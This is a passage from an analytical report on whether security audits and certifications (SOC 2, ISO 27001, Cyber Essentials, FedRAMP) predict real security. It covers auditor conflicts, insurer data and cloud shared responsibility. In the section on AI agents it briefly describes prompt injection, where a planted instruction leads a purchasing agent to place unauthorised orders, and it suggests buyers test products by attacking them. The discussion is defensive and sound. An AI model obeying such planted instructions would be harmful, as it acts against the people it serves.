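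For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at a randomly chosen group of factories. Because the choice was random, the new rules are the likely cause of any later difference between those factories and the others. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and far fewer factories passed because of false readings. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

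That last result is encouraging evidence that audits can be more than paperwork, since better audits changed what happened at the factories. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change would achieve alone.

SOC 2 has the same basic conflict as Gujarat's system but differs in other ways. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. A SOC 2 opinion depends on professional judgment about dozens of controls, so a false one is harder to prove, which could make the problem worse. But accountants who sign SOC 2 reports can lose their licences, and other accountants review their work. The experiment is good evidence that the conflict can corrupt audits and that reform can work, but it can't be used to estimate how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable.

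Compliance platforms can add a second conflict. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists business arrangements that may threaten an auditor's independence. In some, a platform supplies a large share of the auditor's clients or sets a fixed deadline for finishing each examination. In others, the platform sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee, or makes the auditor pay for access to evidence. An auditor who depends on a platform and gives an unfavorable opinion may lose every client the platform would have sent, not just the one being audited.

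Price can be a clue to whether an auditor's work is reliable. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and nothing would have been left for the two audits. DeepDelver says the customer got only an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

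Lax auditors also attract vendors with poor security. Suppose that 20 out of 100 vendors have poor security, and that all 20 choose an auditor known to pass everyone. The other 80 split evenly between that auditor and a strict one. The lax auditor then has 60 clients, and a third of them have poor security, compared with a fifth of all vendors, so a buyer has reason to be more careful with a vendor that has the lax auditor's badge than with one picked at random. Economists call this adverse selection. Its strength among SOC 2 auditors depends on whether vendors know which auditors are lax, and advertisements for fast, painless audits make that easier to find out.

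### Approved testers that miss flaws

An audit can also fail because the testing is poor, even if nobody is under pressure. Rahaman, Wang and Yao studied this in the payment card industry, where online shops pay scanning services to look for security weaknesses. The industry's standards council keeps a list of approved services.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) describes a test shop that three researchers built with deliberate flaws. They bought scans of it, as an ordinary merchant would. To see which flaws would remain if a merchant followed the scanners' instructions exactly, they made every required fix. The approved scanners missed some of the flaws, so the researchers ran general website scanners on those cases to see whether they would do better.

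The scanning services' terms and conditions prevented publication of the services' names, so a merchant reading the results would learn that approved scanners miss flaws, but not which scanner to avoid. Buyers of agent security products should look for similar terms in their own contracts, since a vendor that forbids customers to publish test results makes products harder to compare.

These scans are more like software audits than pollution readings are, because scans and audits both concern computer security and the client pays for both. But a scan is an automated search for known weaknesses, while a SOC 2 accountant examines how people and systems carry out controls. The study also can't show whether poor tools or bad incentives explain the results, since a scanner that finds little may please its customers. The method still applies to audits, because a tester's approval is less reliable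 if the tester misses a fault that someone planted.

### Checks a buyer can make

Buyers can check who did a vendor's audit and whether the report makes sense, even though most can't plant faults in the audit to test the auditor. The first few checks take less than an hour.

The name and licence number in the accountant's opinion should match the records of the state that licensed the firm. AICPA membership isn't a substitute for this check. SOC 2 Auditors, a guide for buyers, points out that membership is voluntary and that the legal authority to issue a SOC 2 report comes from a state licence and enrolment in peer review. Checking the licence would catch an error DeepDelver found in a draft, which had one audit firm's name on the cover and another's licence number in the opinion.

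**Buyers can ask for the auditor's latest peer review**, in which other accountants examine a sample of the firm's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that enrolled firms must have one every three years. The result is pass, pass with deficiency or fail. SOC 2 Auditors' *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* advises buyers to check what kind of work the reviewers sampled and what any deficiency concerned. A deficiency in SOC examinations matters far more here than one in the firm's training records.

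The date of the review also matters. In May 2026, AICPA told reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file often fails to reveal the problems with template reports. Reviewers who see signs of risk, such as unreasonably short timelines, may now compare about five of the firm's engagements. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), an engagement that ignores a client's particular risks and produces the same tests and report as the others breaches professional standards. A firm that passed in 2025 may not face this closer review until 2028.

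**The buyer can compare the firm's size with its output** by asking how many people perform SOC 2 examinations and how many reports they issue each year. Five examiners working 220 days a year have 1,100 person-days. If they issue 1,000 reports, they can spend about one person-day on each, including planning, testing and writing. That isn't enough for a proper Type 2 examination, even with software that collects evidence automatically.

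The accreditation body's own register is more reliable evidence of accreditation than the logo on an ISO certificate, which is easy to copy. The register should list the certification body and each standard it is accredited for.

**A buyer can check the report for details that could only be true of this vendor.** A filter vendor's system description should cover its own filter, not cloud software in general. Identical risks, sample sizes and test results across vendors' reports are suspicious, but similar opinion letters are not, because accountants use fairly standard wording in them. If the buyer has reports on two vendors from the same audit firm, comparing their test sections is one of the quickest ways to spot a template.

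The parts of the report should also agree with one another. DeepDelver describes a report whose system description claimed all five SOC 2 categories, although the tests covered only security. In the leaked drafts, the test result for the insurance control did not address that control. Anyone who reads the control and the result together can notice such a mistake without accounting training.

The auditor should be able to explain how they did the tests, including how they chose the sample. Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests asking whether the controls reflect the risks in the vendor's industry and whether the tests suit the controls. One would expect a gateway vendor's report to include tests of who can change customers' rules, and if it doesn't, it's worth asking why.

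A buyer should contact the auditor using a phone number or email address from the state's records or the firm's own website, not from the report. The firm can confirm whether it issued the report for this system and these dates. It may owe the vendor confidentiality, so the buyer should ask the vendor to authorise a short conversation. The buyer can then ask who wrote the tests and conclusions, who set the fee, and whether a compliance platform promised the vendor a clean result. AICPA's ethics rules may prohibit advertising such a promise on an auditor's behalf.

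**The buyer can recheck a few controls**, much as someone other than the auditor could check the readings in the Gujarat experiment. The buyer picks three or four important controls and asks for the records behind them, such as the full penetration test report, the latest restoration of a backup, or the approvals for a recent release. A live demonstration is better than a document, because a vendor that has ready-made minutes can send them as evidence. DeepDelver's account suggests that rechecking works. Many large buyers accepted the company's report without reading it, but a few asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't give honest answers quickly enough.

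A vendor that fails one of these checks may have been misled by its own supplier, and its product may still be secure. One company in the Delve files had written its own detailed system description in place of the standard one. The description seemed mostly accurate to DeepDelver, but the company's test results were the same as the other companies'. The fair response is to disregard the report and ask the vendor for better evidence, such as a new examination by an auditor it has chosen itself. If the vendor can't arrange one before the purchase, the buyer can make it a condition of the contract, with a deadline and a right to terminate.

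## Whether meeting a framework makes a system more secure

Even if an honest, careful auditor correctly finds that a company meets a framework, a buyer still needs to know whether meeting it makes successful attacks less likely. The research mostly concerns ordinary company networks, and its results are mixed. Some controls probably help a lot when a company applies them everywhere, but a company can follow a standard fully and still be vulnerable to attack. It is also hard to tell how much certification contributes to security, because careful companies are more likely to get certified.

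### Problems that remain under full compliance

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for security problems that would remain if an organisation did exactly what a standard requires and nothing more. They read three US standards line by line. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax information at government agencies, PCI DSS protects payment card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 covers the security of computer systems that run the power grid.

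At least three researchers read each standard and independently listed problems. The team kept a problem only if everyone agreed on it, then rated its risk based on likelihood and severity.

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
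| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Many of the problems are gaps in instructions. The IRS standard didn't tell technicians to check a backup before restoring it, so they could reinstall an attacker's malware along with the data. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing the weaknesses that a penetration test finds. The NERC standard required only 90 days of logs, although some intruders stay hidden for years. In a few places a standard made security worse. For example, the IRS still required passwords to expire, which encourages people to write them down.

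Four compliance experts then assessed 49 of the 148 problems, including most of the serious ones. They confirmed 36 from experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. They confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they assessed in the IRS and PCI standards, but only one of nine in the NERC standard, where they considered seven plausible. The researchers had read only CIP 007-6, and the NERC expert, who had helped write that family of standards, pointed out that its other documents help to protect the same systems.

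Of the three problems with the highest risk rating, the experts confirmed one, called one plausible and rejected one. The rejected problem was insufficient background checks. An official at New York City Cyber Command said that combining records from the places a person has lived and worked was standard practice, though the IRS standard doesn't require it.

Organisations often do more than a standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. The 148 problems are therefore a better guide to what a standard permits than to what a typical compliant organisation does. Still, all four experts in the earlier study had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, so some organisations probably stop at the minimum.

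Stevens and colleagues didn't compare compliant organisations with non-compliant ones, so their study can't show whether compliance helps overall. A standard with 46 problems may still prevent many breaches. Compliance also takes staff time. Preparing for one IRS audit occupied New York's compliance team and several technicians for about four months, and another organisation in the study had a tenth of its staff working only on compliance.

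The organizations behind the standards responded differently. The PCI council's working group had already changed the rule on network segmentation in its draft of version 4, and was considering the comments on ambiguous requirements. The NERC expert said future working groups would discuss the findings, but the next revision was years away. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. MITRE, which catalogues software flaws, said compliance documents were outside its scope.

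Half of the IRS problems were in a section the IRS had copied from old versions of NIST SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. A vendor that maps its product to an outdated version of a framework may likewise repeat problems that the framework's owner has already fixed.

### What the Cyber Essentials controls can block

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has some of the best evidence in its favour, partly because its scope is so narrow. It has five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, and a certification body reviews their answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of their systems.

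Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the five controls came from a study of attacks on several large organisations. Government analysts concluded that one or more of the controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. According to a brochure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), people suggested many other controls, but the designers kept the original five after asking whether each suggestion would make a tangible difference against an attacker working over the internet with publicly known tools.

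In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues at Lancaster University tested the controls against that kind of attacker, though only on paper. They picked 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014, replaced any that didn't suit the study, and judged whether the controls would stop someone from exploiting each one. The controls fully mitigated 131, partly mitigated 61 and failed against 8. For nearly all of the 61, a company would remain exposed until the software maker released a patch.

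The study is better known for a figure of 99%, which comes from models of four small companies' networks. That figure counts partly mitigated vulnerabilities, about a third of the total. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), repeats the 99% without mentioning this. The controls fully mitigated 65.5% of the full list of 200 vulnerabilities.

The government-funded Lancaster study excludes insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker). A peer-reviewed version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, concludes that the controls seem to work well against the threats their designers had in mind. That conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, goes much further and says the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

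In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues obtained a security company's reports on 50 real breaches. Of these, 45 had enough detail to use. For each one, the researchers drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have blocked the attacker.

In the first phase of the attacks, the five controls would have been enough on their own in 17 of the 45 cases. The other 28 also needed measures such as staff training or monitoring. When the researchers looked only at the earliest steps within that phase, the five controls were enough in 25 cases. Their conclusion that the controls stop most attacks early therefore depends on the narrower count.

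These are judgments made in hindsight, and the sample contains only attacks that succeeded, so it cannot show how many attacks the controls stopped. The study is more useful for showing what the five controls lack. Logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 of the 45 incidents, and user education in 23.

### Insurance claims and the selection problem

Insurance claims come closer to measuring what a buyer cares about. Anne W reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. DSIT cites an earlier figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy.

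The comparison with holders of the same policy is helpful, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. Companies that care about security are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have had fewer breaches anyway, which researchers call selection.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in claim rates between certified and uncertified companies. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that careful companies have a 1% chance of making an insurance claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the claim rates will be 1.45% and 8.2%, so certified companies will make 82% fewer claims.

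A gap of 92% is harder to explain by how careful the companies are. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, the careless ones would have to make insurance claims 12.5 times as often. The controls therefore probably account for some of the difference, especially since the studies of vulnerabilities and breaches give good reasons why they should work, but we can't tell how much from the insurance figures.

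Certified organisations show clear signs of selection. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, less than 1%. DSIT puts the share at 31% for large businesses and 0.2% for those with fewer than ten staff. Certified organisations also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme, though DSIT warns that they may be overconfident.

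DSIT's evaluation can't show whether certification makes organisations more secure, because it didn't measure attacks. Its contractor surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protect them against common threats. But the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection. Three-quarters of the certificate holders had also taken security measures beyond the five controls. If they have fewer breaches, those extra measures may be part of the reason.

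Companies that had to get certified would make a better test than those that volunteered. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Comparing these companies' claims before and after the requirement, and with those of similar companies that never faced it, would remove much of the selection bias.

One case offers partial evidence that meeting a framework improves security. According to NCSC, a large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and security incidents fell by about 80%. Because the company asked the whole network, the result is less likely to reflect only the businesses most eager to get certified. But NCSC mentions no comparison group in its summary, and the company may have made other changes at the same time.

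### Insurers' data on individual controls

Insurance brokers can also compare controls with one another. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

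| Control | Companies that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on systems | 96% | 5.58 |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on devices | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |

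Some of the ratios that Marsh McLennan attributes to the controls seem instead to reflect other differences between companies that have a control and those that don't. Patching critical flaws quickly should matter more than patching high-severity ones quickly, because critical flaws are more dangerous, yet it has the lower ratio. A likely reason is that companies that fix even high-severity flaws within a week are well run in other ways too. The ratio for secure settings compares almost every company with the 4% that lacked the tools, which may have had many other problems.

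Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Oddly, companies that required it for all administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. MFA is very unlikely to cause break-ins, but companies that attract more attacks may be more likely to adopt it. When companies required MFA for remote logins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive systems, the ratio rose to 1.44, meaning they had fewer incidents.

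The analysts considered each control separately and didn't adjust for the others. They also relied on companies' own answers. Since insurers now require some of these controls, companies have a reason to describe them generously.

An August 2025 update focuses more on how thoroughly companies use a control. Reinsurance News reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection (software that watches for signs of an attack) was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, going from no coverage to full coverage would be associated with a reduction of about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds of MFA. These differences are useful but much smaller than the largest ratios in the earlier report.

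Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly every company now has some form of MFA, so having it separates safer companies from riskier ones less well than it used to. The same could happen with SOC 2. If every vendor on a buyer's shortlist has a SOC 2 report, the buyer can't choose between them by checking for one, though the contents of the reports might still help.

### What this means for ISO 27001 and SOC 2

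The Cyber Essentials figures and the insurers' ratios can't be used as evidence about ISO 27001 or SOC 2. Cyber Essentials requires the same five controls of every organisation, while ISO 27001 and SOC 2 give a company much more freedom to choose its controls.

One result in DSIT's evaluation suggests this freedom matters. Of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 55%. The organisations may have had other safeguards, so the result doesn't mean they suffered more breaches. But a buyer can't infer from an ISO 27001 certificate that a company has the basics in place everywhere.

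Breach rates are hard to measure for either framework. SOC 2 reports have no public register, so researchers can't easily draw a sample. Companies may also not disclose their breaches, and a breach may happen outside the scope of the audit.

A study would also need to be large. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies have a serious breach each year and certification cuts that to 1%. A researcher would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 300 in each group, the expected result is six breaches against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that certification doesn't work. A vendor's claim that its certified customers had no breaches last year is also weak evidence for the benefits of certification.

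Critics sometimes point to certified companies that attackers broke into. Stevens and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which auditors certified as meeting PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before a large breach. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis on Cyber Essentials, refers to similar cases in Britain. These cases show that certified companies can still be breached. Finding out whether they are breached less often would require comparing their breach rate with that of similar uncertified companies.

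### Whether technical controls predict more than documents

Evidence on secure configuration suggests, but does not establish, that specific technical controls protect companies while documents do not. Secure configuration had the highest ratio in Marsh McLennan's first report, and Badva and colleagues judged that it could have helped in 39 of the 45 incidents they studied.

But the first Marsh McLennan report couldn't have tested the conclusion fairly, because its analysts left out incident response planning. They expected it to limit the damage from attacks, not reduce their number. The 2025 update included it, and it ranked near the top. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that companies that regularly rehearse their response were 13% less likely to have a material incident. The firm suggests that rehearsals lead companies to improve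 their other controls. Another possible explanation is that careful companies are more likely to rehearse.

The evidence fits better with a distinction between what a company has written down and what it does across its systems. Rehearsing a plan, for example, is different from only having one on file. Technical controls can also fall short in practice. A company may own a good security tool but run it on only a quarter of its laptops, or leave it in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing.

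The value of checking controls directly is uncertain. Marsh McLennan found its correlations in questionnaires that companies filled in themselves, so even unchecked answers predicted incidents. Intelligent Insurer reports that Marsh McLennan also compared its incident data with a more independent source, the security ratings that the company Bitsight gave 365,000 organisations, and that fourteen of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents. Bitsight sells the ratings and released the results, though Marsh McLennan chose the method.

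Comparing the two levels of Cyber Essentials could show whether direct checking matters, because both have the same controls but only Plus requires an assessor to test them. If it matters, Plus holders should make fewer insurance claims than similar organisations with the basic certificate. The 92% figure doesn't separate the two levels. *Mind the security gap* concludes that neither level works as an independent measure of assurance, and finds that both have problems in large organisations. It bases this conclusion on a survey, a close reading of the scheme's questions and tests, and an interview with one former assessor, not on breach rates.

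### How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

Part of this evidence applies directly to AI agents, because they run on ordinary computers and use ordinary accounts. An attacker who steals an administrator's password or exploits an unpatched server can take over an agent without prompt injection. A vendor that patches quickly and enforces secure settings is probably safer for the same reasons as any other company that does the same.

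The security product itself must also be configured securely. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, gives little protection until the customer loads policies. The findings on MFA and endpoint detection suggest a similar problem with partial coverage. If a company has 40 agents and sends only 30 through a gateway, an attacker can still target the other ten.

Prompt injection is a much worse fit. The designers of Cyber Essentials chose their five controls by studying attacks that kept exploiting the same basic weaknesses, and those controls have not changed in ten years. Prompt injection has no equally settled remedy. In the Lancaster study, a vendor patch would remove most of the partly mitigated vulnerabilities, but an agent that follows a planted instruction may already be running fully patched software. The closest parallel in ordinary security is social engineering, which the study left out.

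Claims data on agent controls will also take time to collect, because insurers first have to ask customers which controls they use and then wait for enough incidents to compare. Marsh McLennan's first report appeared in 2023 and used claims data that ended in November 2021. With a similar delay, a ratio for tool-call gateways would be based on products and attacks more than a year old. In the meantime, a buyer can learn more about a product's resistance to prompt injection by attacking it in a trial than by checking which frameworks its vendor meets.

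## What carries over from a cloud provider's compliance and what does not

Most AI agents run on a cloud provider's computers, and vendors of agent security products often mention the provider's certificates beside their own. Those certificates are relevant because a vendor and its customers can rely on some of the provider's safeguards instead of building them. The vendor and its customers still have to run the rest themselves, including most of the safeguards that limit what an agent can do.

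### Inherited, shared and customer controls

Cloud providers call this division of work shared responsibility. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts controls into three groups. Customers fully inherit one group, the physical and environmental controls, so a company that rents AWS servers doesn't need its own guards at the data centre. Its auditor can normally use AWS's audit report as evidence that the data centre is guarded.

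Other controls are shared, meaning AWS and the customer each do the same kind of work on their own side. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, customers patch their operating systems and applications, and both train their own staff. The customer alone is responsible for the third group of controls, which includes keeping certain data within a particular security zone.

A "shared" control is easy to misread because it covers both AWS's patching and the customer's under one control number. A clean audit of AWS's patching gives no evidence about the customer's. When a vendor's crosswalk marks a control as "inherited", a buyer should ask whether the vendor inherits all of it or only the cloud provider's part.

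The division of responsibility also depends on the service. A customer that rents a plain server has to patch the operating system and configure the firewall. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS does the patching, but the customer still decides who can read the files. A supplier's SOC 2 report lists the customer's duties as "complementary user entity controls", and some suppliers also provide a table that assigns each control to the supplier, the customer or both.

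### A certified host and a customer's mistake

Capital One, a US bank, kept customer data on AWS, which had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification. In March 2019, an outsider sent a request through a misconfigured web application firewall that the bank ran. The request reached an AWS service that gives servers temporary credentials, and the firewall passed the credentials back to her. She used them to list and copy files from the bank's storage, which held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

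The credentials were genuine and the bank had given them permission to read the files, so she didn't have to break into AWS's data centres or defeat its access system. AWS's certificates could be accurate and still not protect the bank from this mistake.

An MIT case study by Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues (2020) compares the attack with version 1.1 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to identify the controls that should have stopped it. Least privilege is an obvious one, since a firewall has little reason to read customers' credit card applications. Monitoring is another, because the bank learned of the theft from an outsider's email about four months later. This comparison, made in hindsight, shows that the framework included relevant outcomes, but not that an auditor checking them in February 2019 would have found the problem.

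A cloud provider's design choices also affect how dangerous a customer's mistakes are, even where the customer is formally responsible for them. In November 2019, AWS introduced a stricter version of the credential service that makes this kind of attack harder, though existing customers had to switch to it.

### What the listings for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore cover

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running agents and connecting them to tools. In May 2026, AWS's *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* cited an "internal assessment" that AgentCore aligned with 19 compliance programmes, including SOC, ISO and the payment card standard. AWS added that outside auditors would review and test the service in their next audit cycles. At that point the list was AWS's own judgment, much like a vendor's crosswalk, although a careful reader could tell this from AWS's wording.

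Outside reviewers have since assessed AgentCore for some programmes. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* included AgentCore by June 2026. In November, AWS listed it as certified under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, at the two levels formerly called Moderate and High.

*Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026) announces reports on 188 AWS services for the year to 31 March 2026, but doesn't name the services. A customer can check whether AgentCore is covered by looking in the report itself, which AWS provides through its customer portal.

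An assessor may not have tested every part of a service that appears on the right compliance list. AWS treats all generally available features of a listed service as in scope unless it excludes them, and has them reviewed "at the next opportunity for assessment". A feature released last week could therefore be in scope before anyone outside AWS has examined it. This rule is practical for a service that changes constantly, but a buyer who depends on a new feature should ask when an assessor last tested it.

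Exclusions and footnotes also help define what a certification covers. The ISO list includes Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, which offers further models. For Bedrock's serverless models, which AWS runs for the customer, a footnote to the FedRAMP list describes the certification as including secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. These safeguards protect the data and the computers, but the footnote includes nothing about whether a model follows an instruction planted in a document.

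AWS leaves the decisions about a particular agent to the customer. Its AgentCore documentation says the customer's responsibility depends on the services it uses, the sensitivity of its data, its own requirements and the law. The documentation directs customers to guidance on setting up identities, permissions and data protection.

### Four companies behind one agent

A deployed agent may depend on four parties, each with its own certificate. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might run on a cloud host, use another company's model, and send its tool calls through an agent security vendor's hosted gateway.

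| Party | What a relevant certificate or report could cover | What remains for others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Data centres, hardware and the separation of customers' systems | Configure the rented services and limit access to them |
| Model provider | Its servers, its staff's access to prompts, and how it releases changes | Decide what the model may read and which tools it may use |
| Agent security vendor | Its hosted gateway, code changes and stored logs | Write suitable rules and route every agent through the gateway |
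| Manufacturer | Its own purchasing system and staff, if the audit's scope includes them | Suppliers still have to carry out their own controls |

Suppose a planted instruction leads this agent to place the forty bad orders that Darapaneni and colleagues describe. The host keeps intruders out of its servers, the model provider protects the prompts, and the gateway vendor reviews every code change. All three certificates could be accurate, and the orders would still go through if the manufacturer never wrote a gateway rule to hold them.

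The certificates also don't combine into one for the whole system, for much the same reason that links in a chain of crosswalks don't. The gateway vendor's SOC 2 report may carve out the model provider, and the model provider's report may carve out the cloud host. A buyer therefore needs each supplier's report and the list of duties that supplier leaves to its customers. For example, if the model provider expects the gateway vendor to restrict who can use its access key, the buyer can check whether the vendor's report includes a control for that.

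The reports may also cover different periods. Suppose the host's report runs from April 2025 to March 2026, the model provider's from January to December 2025, and the gateway vendor's from January to June 2026. Each company has a clean Type 2 report covering at least six months, but no month falls within all three. The buyer therefore has no audit evidence that all three companies' controls were operating at the same time, though this doesn't mean that anything went wrong.

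A buyer can deal with most of these gaps by picking a specific harm, such as an unauthorised order, and asking each party whether its controls would prevent that harm. If the host, the model provider and the gateway vendor all answer that the customer is responsible, the buyer knows it has to build and test the safeguard itself.

### What a compliance dashboard counts

Cloud customers can automatically check part of their own share of the compliance work. AWS and Microsoft Azure both offer sets of rules that inspect a customer's settings. They map each rule to controls in frameworks such as SP 800-53 and show the results as a score.

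One AWS check fails if an AgentCore runtime, the environment in which an agent runs, uses public network mode. AWS rates that failure as high severity. The check is useful because it runs whenever the setting changes, whereas an auditor might inspect a sample once a year. But it examines only the network setting, so an agent with permission to pay any supplier any amount would pass. AWS also excludes runtimes that get their network settings from a separate "capacity provider", so the check may produce no result for some agents.

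The meaning of the score depends on what the tool counts. Suppose a company has 40 runtimes, 39 on a private network and one on a public network. If a pack contained only this check, or an equivalent one in Azure, the company could get three different scores.

| Tool | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Security Hub | Checks that pass, where one failing resource fails the check | 0% |
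| AWS Config rule pack | Combinations of rule and resource that pass | 97.5% |
| Azure Policy | Resources that comply, plus any the customer has exempted | 97.5%, or 100% if the customer exempts the public one |

All three figures are correct, and an attacker can reach the same runtime in each case. A buyer shown a vendor's "98% compliant" dashboard should therefore ask to see the failed checks and the exemptions.

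#### One check, seven requirements

Scores become harder to interpret when one check counts towards several requirements. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that a provider changes its systems by redeploying controlled versions where reasonable, instead of editing them directly. FedRAMP lists seven related SP 800-53 controls for this indicator and six for a second one, on reviewing change procedures. CM-03 and CM-05 appear under both, so the 13 links cover only 11 different controls.

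FedRAMP calls these controls "related" and doesn't treat one passing indicator as proof of all seven, but a dashboard could easily give that impression. Suppose a vendor's dashboard has 20 requirements and 14 checks, with one check linked to seven requirements and the others to one each. If only the check linked to seven requirements passes, the dashboard shows 7 of 20 requirements (35%) in green, although just 1 of 14 checks (7%) has passed. If only that check fails, 65% of requirements are green, while 93% of checks pass.

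As with the login figure in AspisAI, one faulty check would make all seven results unreliable. No setting can satisfy all of CM-03, because the control requires an organisation to review proposed changes and consider their effect on security.

AWS says its sample rule packs are not designed to fully ensure compliance with a standard. Microsoft warns that a result in Azure Policy is only a partial view of a customer's compliance, because a policy may not match a control completely and some controls have no policy.

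In the Capital One breach, a dashboard check for publicly accessible storage would have passed, because the attacker reached the files with valid credentials. A check for roles with excessive permissions might have flagged the problem, if someone had defined which files the firewall needed to access.

### FedRAMP and the evidence behind an approval

FedRAMP lets US government agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. An outside assessor examines the service and FedRAMP reviews the results, but each agency still decides whether to accept the risk. As with SOC 2, the company being assessed hires and pays the assessor.

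In March 2026, ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved a Microsoft service without the evidence its reviewers wanted. The service, GCC High, provides email and office software for sensitive government work. From 2020, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions, then ended the review in October 2023 because they still lacked the diagrams.

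A new team resumed the review in 2024 and examined only two of the many services in GCC High. It found problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. Agencies could adopt it during the review, so refusing became harder as the review went on.

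ProPublica also reports, citing a former reviewer, that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft says that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

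ProPublica's evidence, which includes internal memos and meeting minutes, shows that the approval of GCC High went further than the reviewers' evidence supported, but it doesn't establish that GCC High is insecure. The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. An agency that treats the approval as proof that GCC High is secure is therefore relying on a decision that, according to the GSA, FedRAMP didn't make.

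#### Who reads the monitoring reports

After approval, providers have to keep sending agencies security information such as vulnerability scan results, a process called continuous monitoring. It helps only if the agencies read what they receive. *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems and didn't always review what providers sent.

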